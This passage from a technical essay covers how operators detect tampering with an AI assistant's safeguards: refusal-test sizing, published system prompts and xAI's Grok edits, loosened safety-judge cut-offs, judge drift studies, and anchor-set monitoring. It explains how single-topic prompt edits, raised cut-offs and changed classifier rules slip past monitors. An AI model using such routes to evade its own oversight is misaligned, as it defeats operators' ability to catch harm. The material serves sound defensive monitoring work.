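The smallest test that meets both conditions has 590 requests and raises the alarm at 13 or more wrong answers. On a normal night about 6 answers are wrong, and the chance of 13 or more is 0.74%. After the fall about 18 are wrong, and the chance of 13 or more is just over 90%. An alarm at 12 doesn't work because reaching 90% power takes 551 requests, and at that size the false-alarm rate is 1.07%.

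Accepting 5% false alarms and 80% power reduces the set to 301 requests, with an alarm at 7 wrong answers. Run every night, that test would raise about 12 false alarms a year, compared with fewer than 3 for the larger set. The smaller set is probably not worth using, because people who have investigated a dozen false alarms are likely to investigate the next alarm less carefully.

Real answers don't fit the formula exactly, because some requests are much harder than others and a model tends to treat the same request the same way each night. It therefore helps to compare each request with its own past results as well. If the assistant has refused a request on a hundred nights and answers it on the next, that change is worth investigating regardless of the total number of refusals. The test also needs a way to decide which answers count as correct refusals. If an automated judge does this,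 a change to the judge can hide a fall in correct refusals.

### Why an edit on one topic gets through

The deleted line concerns prescription drugs, and a general set of 590 requests might contain 6 on that subject. If the deletion makes the assistant wrongly answer all 6, and the other 584 requests produce about 6 wrong answers, the total averages just under 12. The alarm threshold is 13, so the chance of an alarm is only 37%. If the deletion works on half of the prescription requests, the chance is 9%. The safeguard fails on all or half of the prescription requests in these cases, but the overall rate of wrong answers rises by a percentage point or less.

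The remedy is to count wrong answers separately for each topic. With 20 requests per topic and an alarm at 4 wrong answers, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 50% on one topic triggers the alarm in 99.9% of runs. Across 50 such topics, the chance of any false alarm is only about 0.2% per run. This method takes 1,000 requests instead of 590, and it covers only the topics that someone has put on the list.

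Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias in a model relatively easy to detect in standard evaluations. That seems right for a bias that runs through many subjects, but it is too optimistic for a prompt edit about one person or country, particularly when the evaluations were run before release on a differently worded prompt. Tests of refusals wouldn't have caught either of Grok's unauthorised edits, because neither made it answer a request it should have refused. The May 2025 edit would have shown up in a test that asks harmless questions about baseball or television and checks the replies for political content.

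### Published prompts as an outside check

Publishing a prompt lets people who don't work for the operator read it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading products in November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again calls Anthropic's openness about prompts industry-leading.

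In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes having an AI tool turn Anthropic's page of prompts into a series of dated files so that he could compare the wording for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 line by line. An outsider who did this regularly could spot a deleted safety line and ask about it.

But even companies that publish their prompts leave gaps. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and apps but not its API, and the Future of Life Institute cites Willison's finding that the published Claude prompt left out the descriptions of the model's tools. A model can also have a prompt that users don't expect. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying any instructions, and it answered correctly, which implied that a hidden prompt had given it the date. Adding his own instruction to speak French didn't remove the hidden prompt.

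A larger problem is that readers can't check whether the published prompt is the one in use. Asking the chatbot to recite its prompt gives some evidence, and Willison trusts the result more when several different requests produce the same wording. This is much weaker evidence than a hash comparison inside the company, and an edit that lasts a few hours may be gone before anyone outside looks. Publishing prompts is more useful for judging approved wording and reconstructing incidents than for stopping them.

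### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI's statement after the May 2025 incident, which VentureBeat reproduces, contains three promises. xAI would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review "every prompt change". It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. And a team would be on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

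xAI kept the first promise in part. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that the company regularly released prompts for several Grok products, including the bot on X and text that it adds for API customers. When xAI changed Grok 4's instructions in July 2025 to stop it from looking up Musk's opinions, Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit. Outsiders could even see xAI later append three words to a related instruction. The collection didn't contain the wording that xAI blamed for that month's antisemitic posts, though, and Willison suggested that the repository update itself whenever a new prompt goes live.

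The record since then is mixed. In 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had let its collection lapse by then or he didn't count it. Willison (2026) also examined the code of Grok Build, xAI's programming agent, in July. It contained the main prompt, but he notes that xAI had released everything in a single commit, so readers couldn't see how the wording had changed.

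There is no good public evidence either way on the second promise. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of June 2026 (xAI, 2026) lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards, as high-priority instructions that enforce its refusal policy. It also names insiders among the threats xAI's security must address. Its security section describes encrypted weights, role-based access and regular access reviews, but no review of prompt changes. The checks may exist without appearing in a public document.

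The evidence on the third promise is somewhat worse for xAI. Less than two months after announcing the team, the company left the July update live for 16 hours. This suggests that whoever was watching couldn't act quickly. It doesn't prove that nobody was on duty, since the offensive posts may have started well after the update. The 2026 framework lists real-time monitoring, alerts based on public comments on X, and reports from staff and users as ways of finding incidents, but it doesn't mention a round-the-clock team.

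### Provable inference

Provable inference aims to tie a single output to the system that produced it, whereas the methods above check the prompt or check answers in bulk. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) defines it as a technique for signing a model's outputs so that they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. The company, which listed it among its "moonshot" security projects, was concerned that very sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training to sabotage Anthropic's work or use the model for their own purposes.

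In an update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that it has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. During this work, it began signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), which revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it sees several ways to reach the goal. The company is the only source for these results, and its update doesn't describe the method or give an error rate.

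The prototype checks only the weights (*θ* in *P*(*y* | *s*, *x*; *θ*)), so it would miss our engineer's deletion, as a checksum would.

The operator could extend the same machinery to cover the prompt by including the hash of the system prompt *s*, as well as the identity of the weights, in the signed record for each output. An auditor who held the approved wording could then confirm that it was in force for a given answer, without the operator having to disclose it to anyone else. Another possible method is to rerun the model on the recorded input and check whether the recorded output is plausible. If the log contained the approved prompt but the model had received a different one, the recorded output might be improbable under the approved prompt. A small edit that barely affected that answer would be hard to detect this way.

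Per-output records would be most valuable after an incident. If every output carried a hash of its prompt, an operator could list the conversations that ran without the prescription line, review those answers and warn the people who received them. A change history alone shows when the altered wording was live, but the operator has to guess which servers and products had loaded it.

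## Changing what the automated judge counts as a violation

If someone loosens the automated judge's criteria, nightly tests that rely on the judge can keep passing while the assistant gets worse. Hash checks on the weights and the system prompt won't reveal the change.

### Filtering live outputs and scoring tests

Loosening the criteria of a judge that filters live replies raises its miss rate *m*, so more harm reaches users until somebody restores the old criteria.

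At a release gate, the judge scores a new model's answers to a set of test requests, and the model passes if the share of answers that break the rules is below a limit. In an invented example, the limit is 3% and a new model gives 40 violating answers to 1,000 requests. A judge that misses 5% of violations counts 38, so the model fails with 3.8%. A judge that misses 30% counts 28, so the same model passes with 2.8%, and the operator releases a model with a higher *p*. Restoring the judge later doesn't withdraw that model, so someone also has to rerun the gate for every release that the loosened judge scored.

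OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes automated judges used both to filter content and to grade safety tests. OpenAI's internal model Safety Reasoner assesses content on its platform. Because the model is slow, smaller classifiers select what it assesses, and in some circumstances it runs in the background after the user has received the reply. For the safety tests, OpenAI used language models to judge whether answers broke its policies. OpenAI doesn't say whether the filter and the graders share any policy text. If they do, a single edit to that text could let a worse model pass the tests and then let more of its output through the filter.

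### The parts that can change

The result can change if the operator alters the judging criteria, switches to another version of the judge model, or combines the scores of several classifiers differently.

| Part | Effect of loosening it | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Content that used to break a rule is now allowed | Old and new wording; for a trained classifier, also new training data and a new version |
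| Scoring guide | The same content gets a lower score under the same policy | Old and new wording, and a shift in the scores |
| Cut-off | The same scores produce fewer flags | One changed number in a configuration; stored scores stay the same |
| Judge model version | The same text produces different scores | A new version number, if the operator records one with each score |
| Test cases | The release gate contains fewer requests that the model would fail | A changed list, and results that no longer compare with last month's |
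| Rule for combining scores | The same individual scores block fewer outputs | A change in code or configuration; each classifier's own scores stay the same |

The rule for combining classifiers' verdicts gets little attention, although it can matter more than any single cut-off. Suppose two classifiers catch shares *c*₁ and *c*₂ of the violations and make their mistakes independently. If the operator blocks an output when either classifier flags it, the system catches 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) of the violations. If both have to flag it, the system catches only *c*₁ × *c*₂. At a hypothetical 90% for each classifier, changing "either" to "both" lowers the share caught from 99% to 81%, which raises the number missed per 1,000 violations from 10 to 190. A test of either classifier alone would not detect the change, because each would still catch 90%.

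*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic arranged two classifiers in a cascade to save computing costs. The first screens every exchange and passes those it flags to the second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. Anthropic set the first classifier's cut-off low enough to catch the vast majority of known attack examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Raising that cut-off would weaken the whole system even if the second classifier stayed the same, because the missed exchanges would never reach it. The share of traffic passed on would also fall, so an operator with a cascade should monitor that share as well as the number of blocked outputs.

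A later version of the system reads signals from inside the guarded model in its first stage and combines them with a separate classifier's score in its second. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or about 50 exchanges in 100,000. At that rate, a small service that lost half its flags could have trouble telling the loss from an ordinary quiet day.

### A falling violation rate on the dashboard

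Many operators would track the share of outputs that the judge flags and call it the violation rate. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 outputs break the rules, and the judge never flags a harmless one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge catches 950 violations, and the dashboard shows a violation rate of 0.95%. If someone raises the cut-off to 0.8, the judge catches only 700 of the same 1,000, and the displayed rate falls to 0.70%.

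The outputs haven't changed, and 1% of them still break the rules. But 300 violations now get past the judge instead of 50, six times as many. The dashboard rate is

*v* × (1 − *m*)

where *v* is the true share of violations and *m* is the judge's miss rate. The rate falls if the model improves, which lowers *v*, and it falls in the same way if the judge gets worse, which raises *m*.

| Case | True violations | Flagged | Dashboard rate | Missed |
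|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 0.5 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95% | 50 |
| Cut-off 0.8 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70% | 300 |
| Cut-off 0.5, improved model | 737 | 700 | 0.70% | 37 |

The last two rows look identical on the dashboard and in the review queue, which shrinks by 250 items in both. A manager with a target for the violation rate would welcome either.

The operator can tell a changed cut-off from an improved model by having people check a random sample of outputs the judge did not flag. In a sample of 5,000, they should find about 15 violations if the cut-off changed, but only about 2 if the model improved. If the operator stores each output's score and not just the decision to block or allow it, applying the old cut-off to the stored scores can reveal a changed cut-off with much less reading. Here the old cut-off still gives 950 flags, so the outputs can't have improved. If someone changed the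 policy text, the scoring guide or the judge model, the scores from before and after the change come from different judges, and the operator has to score the same outputs again.

An honest engineer might raise a cut-off because automated judges do flag harmless outputs. An early prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). That rate was unworkable for a public service, and the company reset the cut-offs when it built the next version.

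### How closely the result follows the text

The effect of editing the policy text depends on whether the judge reads the text each time or learned it during training. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they interpret a policy supplied by the developer each time they classify something. Developers can change the policy as needed, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes, so an edit can affect the next output the model classifies without a training run or a new version number. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* lists engineers and technical programme managers among the intended users, so people in several teams may have a reason to edit the text.

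Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't apply a policy exactly as written. In one internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, if there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score only 47%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

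The models also write out their reasoning, but this may not show how they applied the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. The operator should store the policy's hash with each decision to be able to tell later which policy was in force.

Anthropic's classifiers involve more steps between the written rules and the result. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution" that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model generates example requests and answers for each category. The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples, add known attack techniques, and train the classifiers on the results. Finally, they try many combinations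 of cut-offs and keep the one that catches the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on wrongly refused requests. For one set of ordinary conversations, the limit was half a percentage point of additional refusals.

Moving an item from the constitution's harmful list to its harmless one would not affect users straight away. The edit would first have to go through data generation, training and testing, and each step leaves a record and gives somebody else a chance to notice. Changing the cut-off involves no such delay, so an operator that guards the constitution carefully but lets any on-call engineer change the cut-off has left the faster route open.

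The written lists can have a large effect over time. The classifiers that followed the prototype increased refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points, after Anthropic expanded the harmless list, reset the cut-offs and varied the training examples more. But they also used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons, so the difference from the prototype's 44% doesn't measure the effect of the lists alone.

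Some evidence suggests that judges resist changes to their written criteria. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, most of them general-purpose language models, with different definitions of what is unsafe. Removing the definition altogether changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The paper also tested two altered definitions on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. One allowed any mention of self-harm and forbade any mention of sexual content, while the other forbade even neutral information about sensitive subjects. To follow these definitions, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed 5%.

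The judges could follow unfamiliar rules unrelated to safety. Most classified every example correctly under a rule that only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers presented the altered safety definitions as a choice between "category 1" and "category 2", without mentioning safety, the number of changed verdicts more than doubled. The judges had apparently interpreted the altered definitions correctly, but what they had learned about safety in training outweighed them.

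This resistance would be only a weak protection against an insider who loosens the policy text, even though part of the edit would have no effect. In these experiments, only the self-harm rule loosened the policy, and the rest made it stricter. A model trained specifically to apply a supplied policy may also follow a bad edit more closely than the average judge did. Changing the cut-off meets no such resistance, because it is only a comparison between two numbers. The resistance also hinders honest corrections. When an operator tightens its policy after an incident, the judge's decisions may change much less than the new wording implies, and the operator will discover this only by measuring.

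### Measurements of judge sensitivity in 2025 and 2026

Judges can also become less reliable when nobody has changed the criteria. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, a news report and a story while keeping its meaning. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge classified as safe.

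| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points. HarmBench's judge missed 6 originals and 18 stories, a large difference even in a small sample, while WildGuard's rise comes from five answers. LLaMA Guard missed no more stories than originals, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless stories, compared with 12% of the harmless originals. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be less affected by style.

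The result also matters for prompt changes. A system prompt that tells an assistant to write like a storyteller changes the style of its replies, and with a judge like HarmBench's, that could triple *m* without any change to the judge. A reviewer who approved such a prompt because its wording is harmless would miss this effect. An operator should therefore retest its judge after any substantial change to the assistant's style.

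The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt that all used the same definition of harm. Some asked for a verdict on each claim in an answer and others for one overall verdict, and some gave the judge an expert persona. Each combination came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used all 12 prompts to judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, producing 28,812 judgments.

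Across 12 judge prompts, the measured share of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3, one of the six models, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the judge saw the same answers each time. Most of this variation came from surface wording, such as whether the prompt called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". Prompts with the same structure and kind of framing gave results up to 20.1 percentage points apart. If a release gate had a limit of 20% (an invented figure), DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of the prompts and fail with nine.

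The share of answers judged harmful changed most for copyright, where people also disagree about what counts as harmful. It moved by 39.6 points there, by 4.3 points for chemical and biological topics, and not at all for harassment. The change for chemical and biological topics is still considerable, because the judge called only 5.5% of those answers harmful on average. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment measures how much the prompts disagree but can't establish which prompt was right or how many violations each one missed.

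A second experiment by Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 classified an average of 14.2% of answers as harmful, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GLM-5 had received all the prompts with the third wording, which had also produced the highest rates when Claude was the only judge, so the wording may explain at least part of the gap.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) isolates a change of model version more cleanly. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge of quality, and scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift appeared in two different sets of material, one of them summaries. Li detected it with an anchor set, a fixed group of cases with human labels. The scores measured quality, not safety, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a safety judge. But if all of a safety judge's scores fell by 0.05,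 the effect would be the same as raising the cut-off by 0.05. The company that provides the judge model can cause such a shift with an update, without any insider being involved.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge can still pass its benchmark while its preferences shift in a particular domain. Whoever approves a change to the criteria therefore needs separate results for each domain the judge covers, not just an overall benchmark score.

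These measurements make it harder to accuse anyone, because ordinary maintenance, such as clarifying a sentence or switching to a newer model, can change a violation rate as much as deliberate tampering would. A sudden change in the rate is a reason to check what changed and who approved it, but it isn't evidence of bad intent.

### Telling a policy revision from tampering

Suppose the policy forbids advice on changing the dose on a prescription, and someone proposes an exception for doses that a doctor has approved. Patients have good reasons to ask about approved doses, and a strict judge may block many of their questions. But an insider who wanted the assistant to help people alter prescriptions could propose the same exception. The operator can't tell the two motives apart from the text alone, and has to look at the reason for the edit, its approval and its effect on old cases.

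A useful reason for changing the judge's criteria names a problem that someone else can check and the cases that should change. Reviewers can test a claim like "The judge blocked 60 harmless questions about doses last month, and these should now pass", but "improve accuracy" is too vague to test. Whoever proposes the change should write the reason down before anyone sees the new results, because it is easy to find a justification once the effects are known.

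As with a prompt edit, someone should approve the final wording before the change takes effect. The approver needs the authority to loosen that part of the policy and should approve every part that changed. For example, if a change edits the policy text and also raises the cut-off, approval of the wording alone isn't enough.

To test whether the edit does what its author claimed, the operator runs the old and new versions of the judge on the same stored outputs, keeping everything else the same. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the old version flags 220 and the new one flags 185, including 180 that both flag. Someone other than the edit's author then reads the 45 cases on which the versions differ, 40 flagged only by the old version and 5 only by the new one.

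If 36 of the 40 newly allowed outputs answer harmless questions about doses and 4 are real violations, the edit does roughly what its author said, and the approver can decide whether allowing those 4 is acceptable. If 30 of the 40 explain how to forge a prescription, the operator should reject the edit, whatever its author intended. The total falls from 220 to 185 in both cases, so reading the outputs is the only way to tell them apart.

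Some verdicts may change by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The operator can estimate how many by running the old version twice on the same cases. If 15 verdicts differ between those runs, a similar number of the 45 changes may have nothing to do with the edit. The method also depends on which old cases are in the store. If few of them involve prescriptions, the operator needs to write new ones before it can trust the comparison.

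A genuine revision also makes some old labels wrong. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a moderation dataset it had published in 2022, it adapted one of its policies "to account for subsequent changes". Such adjustments are necessary because a judge that correctly follows the new policy would otherwise be marked wrong, but they are also a risk because anyone who can relabel the test cases can make a loosened judge look accurate. The operator should keep the old labels alongside the new ones and record who changed each label and why. The same applies to reviewers' decisions if the operator uses them to tune the judge.

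Freezing the criteria would avoid these problems but create worse ones. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the constitution regularly as tests reveal weaknesses, and keeping regression tests, which check whether a new version does worse on cases the old one handled well. During a change, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same live outputs for a few days and put both rates on the dashboard. In the earlier example, the dashboard would show 0.95% and 0.70% for the same day, so anyone looking at it could see that the change in the judge caused the fall.

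## Detecting a changed judge with fixed human-labelled cases

Running the old and new judges side by side can show whether a falling violation rate comes from a better assistant or a more lenient judge, but only if the operator knows the judge has changed. If someone edits the judge without review, or the company that supplies the judge model updates it without notice, the operator has no reason to run the comparison.

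The current judge rescores an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled cases, at regular intervals. Because the cases stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores means the judge has changed.

School testing has long checked human scorers in the same way. NAEP, the US national assessment of school pupils, gives its current scorers answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, from NCES, the government agency that runs NAEP, covers reading answers that nine-year-olds wrote in 2012 and scorers marked again in 2020.

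### From a score to a gap

Li turns the anchor set into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. Before monitoring starts, people give each anchor a label *h* between 0 and 1. From then on, the monitoring software regularly draws one anchor at random and sends it to the current judge, which gives it a score *y*. The gap between the two is

*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1) / 2

The difference *y* − *h* ranges from −1 to 1, and the formula rescales it to between 0 and 1. If the judge's score matches the human label, *g* is 0.5. If the judge gives 0.9 to an answer that people rated 0.7, *g* is 0.6.

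The method works even if the judge disagrees with people. At the start, the operator records *q*, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels over the whole anchor set, and the test checks for departures from *q*. A judge that has always scored slightly higher than the human labels causes no alarm unless that gap changes.

Li's judges score quality, so a more lenient judge gives higher scores and *g* rises. Many safety judges instead give higher scores to worse content, so *g* falls when they become more lenient.

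### Multiplying the evidence

The test keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. To look for growing leniency, it multiplies this number after each anchor by

*e* = 1 + *λ*(*g* − *q*)

The evidence increases when the gap is above *q* and decreases when it is below *q*. A second running product is used to detect growing harshness, with the sign reversed so that *e* = 1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*).

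Statisticians call *e* an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as the winnings of someone who bets against a claim, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Here the claim is that the judge hasn't changed, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The software has to set *λ* before it reads the score, because otherwise it could bet heavily only when the gap was high. Li calculates *λ* from the earlier gaps, so the bet grows when those gaps have consistently leaned one way. An upper limit on *λ*, 1/*q* for the leniency bet, keeps the product from becoming negative.

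If the judge scores *R* separate criteria, there are 2*R* running products, one for leniency and one for harshness on each criterion. The alarm sounds when any of them reaches 2*R*/*α*, where *α* is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

In an invented case with one criterion, *α* = 0.05, *q* = 0.5 and *λ* fixed at 1, the threshold is 2/0.05 = 40. The judge now scores every anchor 0.2 higher than the human label, so *g* is always 0.6 and each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. The evidence is 37.4 after 38 anchors and 41.1 after 39, so the alarm comes at the 39th anchor.

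Real gaps vary, which slows the test. If *g* alternates between 0.8 and 0.4, the average is still 0.6 but the alarm comes at the 45th anchor. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If the judge scores every anchor only 0.05 higher than before, about as much as in Li's version change, the same fixed bet needs 150 anchors. A bigger bet would be faster but riskier. At the upper limit of 2, a single gap of 0 would permanently reduce the leniency product to zero.

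### Why the operator can check after every score

If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps still average *q*. Since the software chose *λ* beforehand, the average value of *e* is 1 + *λ*(*q* − *q*) = 1. The running product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. No betting system or stopping rule can raise the gambler's average holding above 1.

Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 40. If that happened in more than one run out of 40, those runs alone would bring the average above 1, which fair bets can't do. The chance of ever reaching 40 is therefore at most 1/40, or 2.5%. This result is Ville's inequality. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

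In the invented case, the leniency and harshness products each have at most a 2.5% chance of ever causing a false alarm, so the chance that either does is at most 5%. With *R* criteria, each of the 2*R* products has at most an *α*/(2*R*) chance, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most *α*.

That limit applies to the whole period of monitoring, however often the operator checks. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) even allows the rule "stop when your boss tells you to". This flexibility makes the threshold somewhat cautious. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a fixed number of scores could use a lower threshold, but the guarantee might fail if monitoring continued past that number.

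An ordinary significance test has no protection against the false alarms that build up with repeated checking. A z-test at the 5% level compares the recent average gap with the starting one and raises a false alarm in about one check out of 20. Li repeated such a test after every new anchor score, in streams with 240 anchor scores each. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, while the betting test did so in 2 of 60. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, the z-test raised an alarm before the change happened.

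Li calls the repeated z-test the industry default, but it is a weak baseline. Page–Hinkley, an older change-detection method that Li first tuned on unchanged streams, is a stronger one. It raised false alarms in only 8% of unchanged streams, but it also detected only 8% of the version changes.

### Blaming the system or the judge

An anchor alarm gives no information about the product, so Li runs a second test on live outputs, which raises an alarm when their scores fall. Li combines the two alarms to reach a verdict. Li calls the product "the system". *W* is a waiting period measured in live outputs.

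| Which alarms sound | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No change |
| Live outputs only | System |
| Anchors only | Judge |
| Both, with the anchors first or at most *W* outputs later | Judge |
| Both, with the anchors more than *W* outputs later | System |

A harsher judge lowers the scores of both anchors and live outputs, but a worse product can't affect the anchors because their text is fixed. After an alarm on live outputs, the rule therefore has the operator wait to see whether the anchor scores also fall. A longer wait delays a finding that the product got worse, but it doesn't raise the limit on false findings that the judge changed.

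If both alarms sound close together, the verdict is "judge" even if the product has also become worse. Li chose this rule because a changed judge can't give reliable evidence about the product. An operator who gets this verdict should restore the old judge and rescore recent outputs before concluding that the product is fine.

### What the experiments found

Li used 1,498 assistant answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers, and the change came at answer 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. With *R* = 5 and *α* = 0.1, the alarm threshold was 100. Li then repeated everything with the same settings on human-rated summaries of Reddit posts.

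| Result | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Version change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge (*W* = 300) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms by the betting test, no change | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False alarms by the repeated z-test, no change | 75% | 67% |
| Worse product correctly identified (judge unchanged) | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

On the assistant answers, the alarm went off a median of 498 answers after the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, or about 100 anchor scores. With fewer anchors (50) and one rescoring every 20 answers, the test caught the switch in only 4 of 60 runs. The 60 runs behind the perfect score are random redraws of the same model swap, so they show only that the method reliably detects this particular change. Another table in the preprint gives a 97% detection rate for what appears to be the same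 setup.

For the other experiment, Li kept the judge model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five criteria, which could make a healthy product look worse. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse. The method attributed the drop to the judge in 91 runs with a waiting period of 50 answers and in 110 with a period of 300. On the summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores further, so the change showed up in the anchors sooner and the method attributed the drop to the judge every time. The preprint's text reports this result as 240 of 240, but its table contains 120 runs.

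The stricter prompt is the better test of attribution. The newer Gemini model gave mostly higher scores, and the test on live outputs reacts only to falling scores, so there was little risk of wrongly blaming the product. An insider who loosens a judge also makes the product look better, so only Li's anchor test would raise an alarm.

In Li's main setup, monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer. A cheap judge scored everything (12.5%), the expensive one scored a 30% sample, and the anchors added 20%. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real declines in the product. These figures cover only calls to the judge models, not the human labels.

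A large service could use a much smaller share of its judge calls on anchors, because detection depends on how many anchors the judge rescores, not on the volume of traffic. If a judge scores a million outputs a day (an invented figure), rescoring 100 anchors every hour adds 2,400 calls a day, or 0.24%.

### How far this carries over to insiders

Li is the preprint's sole author and also ran the repetition on summaries. The experiments covered quality scores, and nobody tried to hide the changes to the judge. Both real changes affected how the judge scored every subject, whereas an insider might loosen the rules on only one subject.

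The simulations also reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave the same anchor the same score, but live judges vary from one call to the next. An operator should estimate *q* from several rounds of scoring, because over thousands of anchors even a small error in *q* could cause an alarm. Li tested only changes that came early in a stream. If the bet depends on all past gaps, a change after a year of stability could take longer to detect.

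Raising the cut-off leaves every score unchanged, so detecting it needs a different measurement. Each anchor goes through the whole filter, and *y* is 1 if the filter blocks it and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented example, people have labelled 200 anchors as violations (*h* = 1), and the filter blocks 190 of them. After someone raises the cut-off, the filter blocks only 140. With *λ* = 1 and a threshold of 40, the alarm comes after about 40 rescored anchors on average.

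The same test takes far longer to detect a change that affects only one topic. Suppose 4 of the 200 anchors are about prescription drugs, and an edit makes the filter allow all four. The number of blocked anchors falls from 190 to 186, and the test needs more than 1,000 rescored anchors on average to raise an alarm. If none of the anchors are about prescription drugs, the test can't detect the edit.

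Comparing each anchor with its own earlier result is much more sensitive to such an edit. One pass through the 200 anchors would reveal four changed decisions, all about prescriptions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested paired comparisons on AI judges of student essays. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five changes in judge version at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. The study also has a single author, and its judges graded writing, not safety.

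A paired comparison also catches changes that cancel out in an average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, but the average score hardly changed. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals one identical score, though it wrote a different explanation for each. An operator who checked only the average gap could miss the change in Gemma and mistake Mistral's near-constant scoring for leniency.

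Zhang and Yang recommend that the operator first check whether the new judge still distinguishes good cases from bad ones, then whether it ranks them differently, and only then whether all the scores have shifted. They did this with about 200 judge calls and put the minimum at around 24 anchor cases, chosen to include both good and bad ones. That minimum may suit a single kind of research proposal, but a safety policy with 50 topics needs more.

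The size of a shift on the anchors is also a poor guide to its size elsewhere. Gemma's average shift towards strictness was almost three times as large on the anchors as on the other proposals. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors than elsewhere. An anchor alarm is good evidence that the judge has changed, but the operator has to rescore real outputs to find out how much harm got through.

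### Building the set and resetting the baseline

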